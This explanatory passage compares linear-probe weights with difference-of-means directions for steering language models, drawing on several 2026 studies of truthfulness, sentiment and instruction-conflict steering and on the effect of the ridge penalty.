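A reward head is a kind of linear probe, a linear model that predicts something from a network's hidden states. Researchers fit probes to detect, for example, whether a statement is true or a review is positive. Many then use the same weights for steering, which means adding a multiple of them to the hidden state to try to make the network's output more truthful or positive. This treats the weight vector that detects a concept as the direction to move the hidden state to change that concept in the output.

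The main alternative is the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes. In the grading example, logistic regression gave the rating a weight of 2 and the grader's leniency a weight of −2. Good responses have an average rating 2 points higher than bad ones and the same average leniency, so the difference of means is (2, 0), with zero for leniency as in the activation pattern. Moving a case along the logistic weights would raise the rating and also lower the leniency.

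Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, examined a whole range of directions between these two. With Δ for the difference of means and Σ for the covariance within each class, the direction is

(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets how far the direction ignores the covariance. In the grading example, this is proportional to (1 + λ, −1). It equals the direction of the logistic weights when λ is 0, becomes (10, −1) when λ is 9, and approaches the difference of means as λ grows.

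By 2023, researchers including Marks and Tegmark had found that the difference of means could steer better than a trained probe. They compared only two directions at a chosen steering strength, so one direction might have looked better because it disturbed the network more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore adjusted the strength until every direction changed the network's next-word predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three language models.

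In all six combinations, the directions that steered best were closer to the difference of means than the directions that detected the concept best. The best probes had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. For truthfulness, however, steering with the best probe had only 21–64% as much effect as steering with the difference of means.

The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered 27–56% better than the difference of means. But this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text to find the direction and to steer. They computed all their directions from the formula, so the results may not carry over exactly to probes trained by logistic regression.

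*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a case in which logistic weights steered a model well. It tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four kinds of conflicting instructions and trained a probe for each. Steering with the average of the four probes reached 0.53 on the paper's main measure of success. The "IID mass-mean" direction separated the classes best, but steering with it reached only 0.16 and caused refusals and repetition.

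This may not contradict Sadeghi and Becker. In Marks and Tegmark's terminology, the "IID" version of a mass-mean probe adjusts the difference of means for covariance. If the paper uses the term the same way, the direction that failed resembles Sadeghi and Becker's best detectors, not the plain difference of means. Averaging may also have helped the logistic probes by cancelling the parts of their weights specific to one conflict. Either way, the direction that separated the classes best was a poor choice for steering.

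Sometimes it hardly matters whether one uses the logistic weights or the difference of means. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the two directions for compassion had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, the averages were 0.94 and 0.80.

The ridge penalty can also determine how close a logistic probe's weights are to the difference of means. It makes each weight proportional to the gap between its feature's observed and expected totals. A very strong penalty keeps the weights near zero, so the probe predicts about 50% for every case. If the classes are the same size, that gap is then half the difference between the two classes' totals, and the weights point along the difference of means. Two researchers who fit logistic probes to the same hidden states with different penalty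 strengths can therefore get different results, one a good detector and the other nearly the difference of means. Papers may mention the penalty strength only in an appendix.
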